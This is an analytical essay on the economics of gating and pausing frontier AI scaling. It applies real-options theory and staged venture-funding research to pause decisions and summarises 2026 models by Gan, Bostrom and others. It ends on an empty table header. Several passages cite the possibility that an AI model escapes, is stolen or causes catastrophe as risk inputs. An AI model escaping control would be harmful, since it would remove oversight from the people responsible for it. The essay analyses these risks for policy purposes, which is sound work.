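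Comparing companies by distance is better than comparing them by a raw count of rounds, because a company's location doesn't indicate its quality. But investors still choose which distant companies to fund, and they may travel only for unusually promising ones. Tian's result supports the idea that gates substitute for direct observation, though the size of the benefit is less certain.

Investors may also not use a gate when they have one. Isin Guler's *Throwing Good Money After Bad?* (2007) studied how venture firms decide whether to keep funding a company, and found that they became less likely to stop as they took part in more rounds. Guler attributes this to politics inside the firm and pressure from other institutions. For example, a partner who has argued for a company in several rounds has their own reputation at stake in the next one.

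Some of this reluctance could be sensible. In the opening example, an investor with 80 still to pay should continue only if the chance of success is at least 32 percent (80/250). After paying 60 of that, the investor should continue at any chance above 8 percent (20/250). A fully rational investor would therefore also stop less often near the end. To show that investors are making a mistake, a study has to show that they continue with projects whose expected payoff is less than the remaining cost.

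This reluctance to stop is expensive if it starts early. Suppose the test in the opening example is perfect, but the investor stops the project after only a fraction *s* of bad results. The project is then worth −25 + 56*s*. An investor who stops 9 failures in 10 makes about 25, and one who stops fewer than about 45 percent of them should expect to lose money.

Venture investors may more often make the opposite mistake and stop funding companies that deserved to continue. Parry estimates that about 40 percent of venture-backed start-ups shut down although they were worth continuing, and that half of those would have gone on to a sale or a stock market listing. Nobody can observe what a closed company would have done with more money, so Parry inferred these figures by fitting a model to the funding histories of American start-ups that first raised money between 2005 and 2015. The model used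 patterns such as the number of rounds, the gaps between them and how the companies ended.

Gates also produce false passes. Parry estimates that, at any given time, 12 percent of the start-ups with money left from their last round should already have closed. The two percentages have different denominators, so they do not measure how often a gate makes each mistake, but they suggest that a system of gates can be too strict and too lenient at once.

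The 40 percent figure depends on the model. In its main version, all start-ups start with the same prospects, and later differences come from luck and information. If investors noticed weaknesses that the model treats as bad luck, some of the closures it counts as mistakes were correct. Natural experiments would be more convincing, but investors do not assign instalments at random. The evidence that investors stage funding as the theory predicts is much stronger than the evidence on how much staging improves results.

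### What a gate on scaling is worth

The arithmetic of the opening example carries over to AI, with different stakes. Suppose again that a new model would bring its developer and customers $20 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, and assume that one such model in twenty would cause one. A developer that releases every model then produces an average loss of $5 billion (20 − 0.05 × 500), counting everyone's gains and losses. A gate that stops a fraction *s* of the dangerous models and a fraction *b* of the safe ones changes that average by

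24*s* − 19*b*

in billions of dollars, before the cost of the tests. A gate that stops half of the dangerous models and a fifth of the safe ones adds about $8 billion per model. If it stops nothing, it adds nothing, however good the tests are and however carefully the company publishes the results.

False passes and false stops also differ greatly in cost. In the investor's example, a false pass wastes 80 and a false stop forgoes 170, so it makes sense to give doubtful projects some benefit of the doubt. In the AI example, a false pass costs $480 billion and a false stop $20 billion, a ratio of 24 to 1. The real ratio could be higher, since a paused model is usually only delayed, whereas a start-up that runs out of money often closes for good. If Parry is right that investors close many companies too soon, that is a serious failing in venture finance, but a gate on dangerous AI models that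 made the same mistake equally often could still be a good one.

A gate can be useful without stopping anyone. A founder may work harder because she knows that the next round is uncertain, and an AI company may finish its safeguards early because it would otherwise have to pause. But the threat works only if people believe it, and a company's staff have little reason to believe it if the gate has never held anything back. A long record of passes could mean either that the models were safe or that the gate would have passed any model.

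The results of Fluck and colleagues suggest that a gate can also lead the agent to prepare less if it expects the principal to set the terms at the last moment. OpenAI's halt clause does not specify the standard for resuming, so a safety team cannot easily work toward it and may reasonably doubt that early work will count. Publishing the standard in advance would give the team a target, much as the promise of fair terms in the second round encourages the founder.

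Large AI companies also lack the main constraint that stops companies in venture finance, which is running out of money unless someone agrees to provide more. They have to rely on their written conditions to stop scaling instead, without the votes and board seats that investors also tend to hold.

Finally, the people who decide at an AI company's gate whether to continue are usually the ones who approved the previous stage. By the time a large training run is nearly complete, the company has spent most of the money, and the remaining cost looks small compared with the value of the finished model. At that point, Guler's investors would be least inclined to stop. Unlike an investor's possible loss, the danger from an AI model does not shrink as the budget runs down, and it may be greatest when the model is finished. A gate before the run begins would be more likely to lead to a stop, because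 the company could still save most of the money.

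## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible step?

An investor at a gate can often postpone the decision. AI companies can do the same, and a promise to pause commits them to waiting until something is ready or better understood. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile, first for developing wilderness and then for building factories.

### Keeping a choice open

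McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, begin with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can wait and still build next year, but it cannot restore the Everglades after building. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the loss of the park, by some margin, whereas the usual advice is to build if they exceed those costs at all.

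Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, had explained where that margin comes from. A planner who expects to learn more about what a wilderness is worth should place extra value on preserving it, even if the planner does not mind risk, because the knowledge is useful only while the wilderness exists. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value quasi-option value, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the step is irreversible, and the delay brings a chance to learn.

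Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple numerical example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the output of a factory built today is worth $1,100, so building now gains $300. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price has gone up, and will then get output worth $1,650 for its $800. In today's money, that plan is worth

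0.5 × (1,650 − 800) / 1.1 = $386

The firm should wait, even though building now would be profitable. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost year of sales would matter more than the protection against a low price, so the firm should build at once.

The $86 advantage of waiting is net of the cost of delay. A firm that waited a year and then built whatever the price would make about $27 less than by building now, but the freedom to cancel after bad news adds about $114. Economists have called both the $114 and the $86 "option value". Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, addressed this confusion after Avinash Dixit and Pindyck published an influential book on investment in 1994. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, sets out the exact relation: quasi-option value is the value of learning for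 someone who waits (here $114), and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of waiting (here $86). Anyone who defends a pause by citing only what we would learn from it uses the larger figure and ignores the cost of delay.

### How large the margin should be

In most markets, news arrives continually. McDonald and Siegel therefore let the value of a project drift up and down at random, and ask when a firm should stop watching and invest. Call the present value of the finished project *V* and its unrecoverable cost *I*. A firm that plans to invest when *V* first reaches some target *V*\* holds an opportunity worth

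(*V*\* − *I*) × (*V* / *V*\*)^β

The first factor is the profit on the day it invests. The second is what a dollar paid on that day is worth now, allowing for the wait and for the chance that the day never comes. A higher target brings a bigger profit later. The target that makes the product largest satisfies

*V*\* / *I* = β / (β − 1)

The exponent β depends on the risk-free interest rate *r*, the payout rate δ, and the volatility σ. The payout rate is the yearly income the firm forgoes by not owning the finished project, as a share of the project's value. The volatility is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in *V*.

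β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √{[(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ²}

In Pindyck's standard case, *r* and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, so σ² is also 0.04. The formula reduces to ½ + √(¼ + 2), which is 2. The firm should therefore invest only when the project is worth at least twice its cost. If the project is worth 1.5 times its cost, investing now gains 50 cents per dollar of cost, but the right to invest later is worth (1.5/2)², or 56 cents.

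Raising the volatility to 30 percent raises the target to about 2.8 times cost. Doubling the payout rate to 8 percent instead lowers it to about 1.4 times cost, because the firm gives up more by waiting. More uncertainty makes an opportunity more valuable but also makes the firm slower to take it. Pindyck suggests this is why oil companies in the mid-1980s, when future prices had become harder to predict, paid more than ever for drilling rights but spent less on developing them.

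An opportunity can also disappear during the wait. McDonald and Siegel show that a steady chance of the project's value dropping to zero has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the standard case, an 8 percent annual chance lowers the target value from twice the project's cost to 1.5 times. A competitor or a pause that nobody manages to end could cause such a drop.

The "twice the cost" figure should not be applied to AI. The firm in these models can lose no more than it spends, which is not true of the public in the AI case. The firm also learns about *V* just by watching the market, whereas learning how to make an AI model safe requires research. It is better to ask directly how much people would learn during a particular pause.

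### What a pause has to teach

Imagine a scaling step, such as training and using a much more capable model, that is worth 100 if the model is safe and −400 if it is not. The chance that it is unsafe is 10 percent. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50

Waiting a year keeps 85 percent of the value. At the end of the year, the developer has a test that catches a share *d* of unsafe models and never stops a safe one. Waiting is then worth

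0.85 × [0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 400] = 42.5 + 34*d*

Waiting is worth more than the 50 from acting now only if *d* is more than about 22 percent. A pause that produces no new information is worth 42.5. Waiting is worth 59.5 if the test catches half of the unsafe models and 76.5 if it catches all of them.

The answer is sensitive to the chance that the model is unsafe, which is also the number people disagree about most.

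| Chance that the model is unsafe | Value of acting now | Share the test must catch if waiting keeps 85% | Share the test must catch if waiting keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | Not worth waiting even for a perfect test | 59% |
| 5% | 75 | 66% | 20% |
| 10% | 50 | 22% | 7% |
| 15% | 25 | 7% | 2% |

Above 20 percent, acting now has a negative value, so the developer should not go ahead without new information.

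In the formula, a year's delay reduces both the harm and the benefit by 15 percent. That makes sense if the 15 percent is a general discount on later outcomes. If delay reduces only the benefit, and an unsafe model would still do the full 400 in harm, then waiting is worth 36.5 + 40*d*, and the test has to catch about 34 percent of unsafe models for waiting to be worthwhile.

A developer that gains the full 100 but bears only a tenth of the harm would never choose this pause, because acting now is worth 86 to it, while waiting is worth only 76.5 even if the test is perfect.

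How long to wait depends on how fast the test improves and how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose each year of work lets the test catch another 10 percent of unsafe models, while each year of delay still reduces the value by 15 percent. At a 10 percent chance of danger, a one-year pause is worth 45.9, which is less than acting now, and longer pauses are worth even less, so the developer should go ahead. At 18 percent, acting now is worth only 10, and the best pause lasts five years and is worth about 20. Two people who agree on how quickly safety research is moving can therefore disagree about whether to pause for years or not at all, because they estimate the danger differently.

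Something similar may explain a disagreement from December 2026. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. Amodei, whose essay Lifland is answering, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. They differ on more than the size of the risk (Amodei also gives weight to competition from authoritarian states), but a higher estimate of the risk would by itself justify a much longer pause.

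### Some things can be learned only by building

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can learn by waiting. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, points out that this is often impossible. A utility planning a nuclear power station can wait to see how regulations and the prices of labour and materials change, because they change whether or not anyone is building. But it can only find out how difficult the station is to build by building it. Pindyck calls this uncertainty about difficulty technical uncertainty, and concludes that where it is the only kind, there is "no value to waiting".

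As in other staged projects, the right to stop can make it worth starting something that looks like a loss. In Pindyck's example, a first phase costing $1 has an even chance of finishing the job, and otherwise the firm needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80, less than its expected cost of $3, but a firm that can walk away after the first phase has an expected gain of

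−1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = $0.40

Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman had reached the same conclusion in 1981 with a model of projects that a firm can stop midway. Weitzman and two colleagues then applied the model to demonstration plants for synthetic fuels and found that learning about costs from the plants could justify building them.

This is the best theoretical case for continuing to scale. Developers cannot observe how a model behaves before it exists, and a year spent studying the old model may reveal little about the new one. The argument supports small steps that the developer can reverse, rather than scaling at full speed, because the firm in the example gains only by spending a little first and keeping the right to stop.

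Such a step might be a trial of the new model at a tenth of the stakes, worth 10 if the model is safe and −40 if it is not. The trial itself has an expected value of 5. If it exposes half of the unsafe models before the developer goes further, and causes no delay, the rest of the project adds 63, for a total of 68. That beats both acting all at once (50) and pausing for a year with an equally good test (59.5).

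The advantage disappears if the trial can cause the whole disaster. If an unsafe model would already do 400 of damage in the trial, the total falls back to 50, because the developer learns that the model is unsafe only after the harm is done. Testing a new product feature on a few thousand customers limits the harm it can do, but training a model that could escape or be stolen may not, however few people have access to it.

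Small steps also leave more decisions open. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) treats each extra unit of a factory's capacity as having two options, one to add it later and one to give it up. The first is a reason to build less today, and the second makes building less risky. An AI company can easily withdraw a model from customers or stop using it for research, but it cannot take back a training method that competitors have copied.

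Pindyck notes that instead of building immediately or merely waiting, a firm can sometimes pay for an engineering study and start construction only if the results are encouraging. A pause in which researchers test safeguards on existing models is this kind of study. Its value for *d* depends on how closely the existing models resemble the next one.

That resemblance is the basis of an argument for pausing late. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) argues that if there is no global agreement and the leading companies have only a few months' lead to use for safety, they should use it at the last possible moment, when they can do alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. In the example, suppose a pause today would produce a test that catches 15 percent of unsafe models, and a later pause would produce one that catches half. The early pause is worth 47.6, less than going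 ahead now, and the late pause is worth 59.5. But reaching the brink could cause the disaster. If the chance of that is above about 2 percent, the late pause is also worse than going ahead now. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and recommends it only as a fallback.

### Would anyone restart?

The canal argument assumes that a government that does not build now can still build later. In November 2026, several writers disputed whether this is true of AI. If a pause would end the investment boom for good, pausing is also irreversible, and continuing is the choice that keeps the option open.

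wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, makes the case against pausing. In this account, two forces drive AI forward, cheaper computing (Moore's law) and growing investment, and most of the recent speed comes from investment. Investment depends on momentum, debt prices and the mood of the market, and markets take fright easily. Once the momentum had gone, restarting would be difficult, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up. Only the slow gains from cheaper computing would remain. wolajacy also holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk.

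Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would take an extremely long time to restart after a pause. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it, and future societies will be as able to pursue it as the present one. Grace compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace admits to possibly missing something, because the opposing view seems so strange.

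Both claims fit into the calculation. If *q* is the chance that development never resumes, and never resuming is worth 0, then waiting is worth

(1 − *q*) × (42.5 + 34*d*)

Waiting is still better as long as *q* is below 16 percent with a test that catches half of the unsafe models, or 35 percent with a perfect test. Grace puts *q* near zero, which leaves the earlier result almost unchanged.

But wolajacy's argument could hold even if development eventually restarted. If each year of delay removed 15 percent of the remaining value, a ten-year winter would leave only about 20 percent (0.85^10). With the same half-reliable test, a 21 percent chance of such a winter is enough to make the pause a mistake, only slightly more than the 16 percent for never restarting. Both writers could therefore be right, because AI could be certain to come back and the delay could still be too long. The field's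 earlier winters, in the 1970s and late 1980s, each lasted for years before ending.

Much then depends on the rate at which delay reduces value, and choosing that rate is partly a moral question. At 3 percent a year instead of 15, a ten-year winter keeps 74 percent of the value, and even a pause certain to cause one would come out slightly ahead (about 52 against 50). A person hoping AI will cure their illness has reason to use a high rate. Someone thinking mainly of future generations could use a much lower one, unless they believe delay brings its own dangers.

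Grace also argues that stopping AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with stopping it too little. A loss of 400 against a gain of 100 is too small to represent that claim. If the loss were 10,000, acting now at a 10 percent risk would be worth −910. Even a pause that never ended would then be better, which would make the dispute over restarting less important. wolajacy rejects Grace's comparison too, so they disagree about both how bad the outcomes are and how likely a restart is.

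There is little evidence about restarting after a pause. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, but that is weak evidence about how investors would react to a year-long pause. The boom might also end without a pause. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) attributes a crash in AI shares to investors deciding that spending on data centres was unsustainable. If the boom could end anyway, only the extra chance of an AI winter that a pause creates should count against pausing.

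A pause could also fail by ending too abruptly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith worries about "overhangs", progress that builds up during restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, notes that research on better algorithms is harder to stop than access to computing power, so some progress would probably continue. In the example, if the built-up progress raised the chance of an unsafe model from 10 percent to more than about 14 percent, a year's pause with a half-reliable test would no longer be worthwhile.

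Carlsmith nevertheless favours "building the brakes", which means creating the ability to stop if the evidence of danger grows stronger. A developer who thinks today's risk is too low to justify a pause can consistently agree, because the brakes are useful if that estimate is wrong. Carlsmith thinks releasing the brakes may be the hard part. An international body that only forbids further progress is easier to design than one that must also approve the next step, because approval might require members to share algorithms and other secrets to judge whether a model is safe.

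A single company can settle some of this in advance. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a limited pause in which a company stops training frontier models and moves its staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. More people working on alignment should raise *d*, while product work keeps revenue coming in and the team together, so less value is lost and *q* is lower. By stating the condition for resuming at the start, the company also tells investors that it does not intend to stop for good, though they may not believe it.

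## What do economic models say about pausing or slowing AI?

The examples in the last section assumed how much we learn from a pause and how much we lose by it. In a few researchers' models of AI, both depend on factors such as how a company divides its computers between tasks, or whether harm shows up before anyone uses the technology. The researchers' recommendations range from waiting for decades to launching at once, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

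### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could keep two promises about a leading AI lab. The first is a risk ceiling, a cap on the hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The second is a development deadline, a cap on how many months late any advance in AI may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake the lab.

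*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, lists four ways to slow American AI companies, starting with a temporary pause as a stopgap. The fourth is a risk ceiling, under which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and no company may exceed, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month. Lifland and colleagues think this option would be best if done well, but they warn that such estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more damage with this rule than with a simpler one.

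Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab going at full speed gets there in 18 months. It spends 45 percent of its computing power (compute) on serving customers, 50 percent on capability research and 5 percent on safety research. Its compute doubles every six months and its own AI speeds up research, so progress is slow for a year and then very fast. The lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

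The hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is the capability of the lab's best AI. The first term, *h*(*F*), is the danger of operating an AI that capable, which builds up every month the AI exists. The second term is the danger of advancing to a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in *S* halves both dangers from then on.

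Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if the lab learns something in the extra time. Otherwise, a lab that takes twice as long goes through the same steps but spends more months operating dangerous AI along the way.

### Can the regulator keep both promises?

The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final AI alone would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, a rate at which the average wait for a catastrophe is about 11 days. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach it.

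In a month at its usual 5 percent share, safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the lab moved all its compute into safety, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. One halving would then take 2.9 months, and the lab would need at least

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months

or 17.2 before rounding. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

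A policy can therefore keep both promises, but only if safety research is about as productive as assumed. If it were 57 percent as productive (17.2/30), the lab would need all 30 months for safety research, and below that no policy could keep both promises. The real minimum is higher than 57 percent, because the lab also needs compute to build the AI. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so a regulator may not be able to rule out that safety research is too unproductive for it to keep both promises.

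The required delay also depends on the starting risk. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the chance were 10 percent and nothing else changed, the final AI would exceed the ceiling by a factor of only about 4.4, and the lab would need 2.1 halvings, or about six months. When Gan lowers the starting risk, he also lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the minimum delay stays at 17.2 months. A regulator who thinks the danger is smaller can therefore demand less delay or set a stricter ceiling.

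### What a pause buys

Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose the lab pauses development for the first 12 months, during which safety research continues at the usual rate and its compute does not grow. What the lab learns that year reduces the later hazard to about 36 percent of its original level, or 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first AI in the scenario is not very dangerous. The total is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

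The fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of outside risk assessment would reduce the risk by that much. Gan treated that regime as a one-year pause and chose the 8.3 percent figure to match. The calculation shows how a pause could work, but it is not evidence that a real one would reduce the risk this much.

Gan's comparisons between different pauses are more informative. If the lab moves its capability-research compute into safety during the year, it learns about twice as fast, and the risk falls to 15 percent. The start date matters too. The hazard that a short pause saves, per month, is roughly

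*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the share of later hazard that a month's learning removes, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later the current AI is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. With safety research at its usual share, a pause after month 15.9 makes things worse.

This contradicts Scott Alexander's advice to pause as late as possible, when researchers can learn from more capable AI. Gan tests a version of that idea in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time for a year-long pause is then month 9.2, but waiting until then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once. In this scenario, pausing too early loses little of the benefit, while pausing too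 late can lose all of it.

### Learning first, then replaying development

One policy in Gan's scenario can keep both promises. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance its AI, while its compute quadruples. It can then follow its full-speed development path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and use the other 87.5 percent for safety. Every advance arrives one year later than it would have at full speed.

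This policy works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes, 21 percent above the bare minimum of 57 percent. Gan's results don't show whether another policy would work between those two figures. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent if the research is 69 percent as productive as assumed, and 2 percent if it is as productive as assumed.

The downside is that customers receive no services for 30 months. Over five years, they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had, because services grow so quickly that most of the five-year value comes after the lab has finished.

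Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the lab does, but a lab with no customers for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for its computers. The policy doesn't depend heavily on fast compute growth, according to Gan's checks, but it does require the lab to keep the compute it has.

If a regulator were sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, it could let the lab learn for only 7.5 months and then give 39 percent of its compute to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, and the risk would again be 8 percent. Measuring how well safety research works would therefore reduce the services lost to a pause, even if the research did not improve.

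### What the two promises leave out

If safety research is less productive than expected, a risk ceiling lengthens the delay. Under the rule Gan simulates, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. If a rule instead fixes how the lab divides its compute, the dates stay the same and the risk rises. Gan compares this with Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis of pollution, in which a regulator can fix either the price or the quantity, but not both.

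In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows the lab by limiting its research compute would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the lab would return with more compute and pass through the most dangerous levels faster. Joe Carlsmith worries about this "overhang", but in this scenario it reduces the risk. The result assumes that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, the benefit could disappear.

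A monthly ceiling can also leave total risk high. A lab that ran exactly at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed with no rule. The policies above do much better only because they stay far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan suggests a cap on total risk over the whole period, which would prevent a lab from running at the ceiling throughout.

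All these magnitudes depend on one forecasting group's figures, which Gan calls judgements rather than estimates. The model represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline, which is the AI Futures Project's guess at how long a rival would take to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that outsiders can measure the hazard.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

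*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that knowledge comes with time, rather than from research as in Gan's scenario. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If there is a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it by then cannot switch back, and the damage they suffer grows with the technology's power.

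In the paper's numerical example, people start with a 20 percent belief that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the belief falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as the belief falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

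In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because faster growth raises the present value of permanent damage. At a 4 percent discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about $71 (1/0.014). If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is $500 (1/0.002). The benefits grow just as fast, but most of them lie far in the future, so a society that starts a few years late still gets nearly all of them. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

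In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator in the model can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

Their case for patience depends on people learning at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) studies learning by doing, in which the evidence comes from use. Gans points out that economists usually worry that companies innovate too slowly, whereas calls for a pause imply that companies are adopting AI too fast.

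If people can discover the harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting, as with Pindyck's power station. After 20 years without the technology, they would still put the chance of disaster at 20 percent. That is a reason to adopt the technology sooner, at least where people can withdraw from a use that goes badly. Whether it is better to assume that people learn by waiting or only through use probably depends on the harm. Disinformation shows up early and on a small scale in ordinary use, but a loss of control over AI might happen only once.

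### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a company can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned, how it learns or exactly how far its interests differ from the public's. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case.

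They prove that an adaptive speed limit is such a rule. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself given what it knows, and it moves the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly without penalty, but not faster.

The last section's example helps explain why this is enough. The public should stop if the chance of danger is above 20 percent, but a company that gains the full 100 and bears only 40 of the 400 in harm will stop only above 71 percent (100/140). So whenever the company's private tests persuade it to hold back, the public would want it to as well. The regulator therefore only has to prevent the company from going too fast, and can leave it free to slow down.

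This depends on the company always being more eager than the public to proceed. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company's ratio of gains to losses is higher than the public's. A speed limit would not encourage a company that was too cautious, perhaps because it feared lawsuits.

They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of these best rules that is time-consistent. This means that, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no better rule to switch to, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance. That is attractive because AI companies often rewrite their own policies. But the proof applies to a regulator that wants what the public wants and can enforce an absolute cap, not to a company that sets its own limit and still has a reason to raise it.

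Koh and Sanguanmoo do not calculate where the limit should be. They say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### Growth against extinction

As Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) models AI as raising economic growth but having a small probability of causing human extinction. The model leaves out learning, and whether to use AI depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

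As a simplified example, suppose AI makes everyone 10 percent richer each year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. They should keep using AI until the multiple reaches 10 (10 percent divided by 1 percent).

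If extra consumption loses value slowly (logarithmic utility), the multiple takes 40 years to reach 10, and by then the cumulative risk of extinction is 33 percent. If it loses value faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), people facing the same technology and the same danger should stop after about four and a half years, when the cumulative risk is about 4 percent.

Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces death rates, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026) notes this finding in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and starts his own argument from it.

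### Counting only people alive now

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might live 1,400 years. Judged on life expectancy alone, launching it now would be better than never launching it if the risk of killing everyone were below 97 percent.

People can also wait while safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, the best delay in years is

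*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
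|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Delays are longest when safety work is moderately effective and when the starting risk is high. Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves little, and a short wait is enough if it achieves a lot.

Bostrom then supposes that safety work goes fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. The advice becomes "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing superintelligence quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before launching it. Gan's baseline favours the opposite order. Bostrom's model assumes that the AI can cause a catastrophe only once someone launches it, so studying the finished system is safe, whereas in Gan's model operating an unreleased system is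 already dangerous. The risk of theft or escape therefore weakens the case for Bostrom's late pause.

The results also depend on whose interests count. Suppose the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity ever reaches a good outcome, and other threats to its survival add up to a risk of 0.1 percent a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is about 1 percent instead of 19. Damon Binder, who studied a similar question in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

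In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that people alive today also care whether humanity continues, and that the choice of moral view largely settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that the paper works out what one element of a plausible view implies and does not give an all-things-considered view. The reply is fair, but it means nobody should use the table alone to decide when to launch.

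### What turns "wait" into "go on"

| | How people learn | What they cannot undo | What delay costs | What would reverse the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
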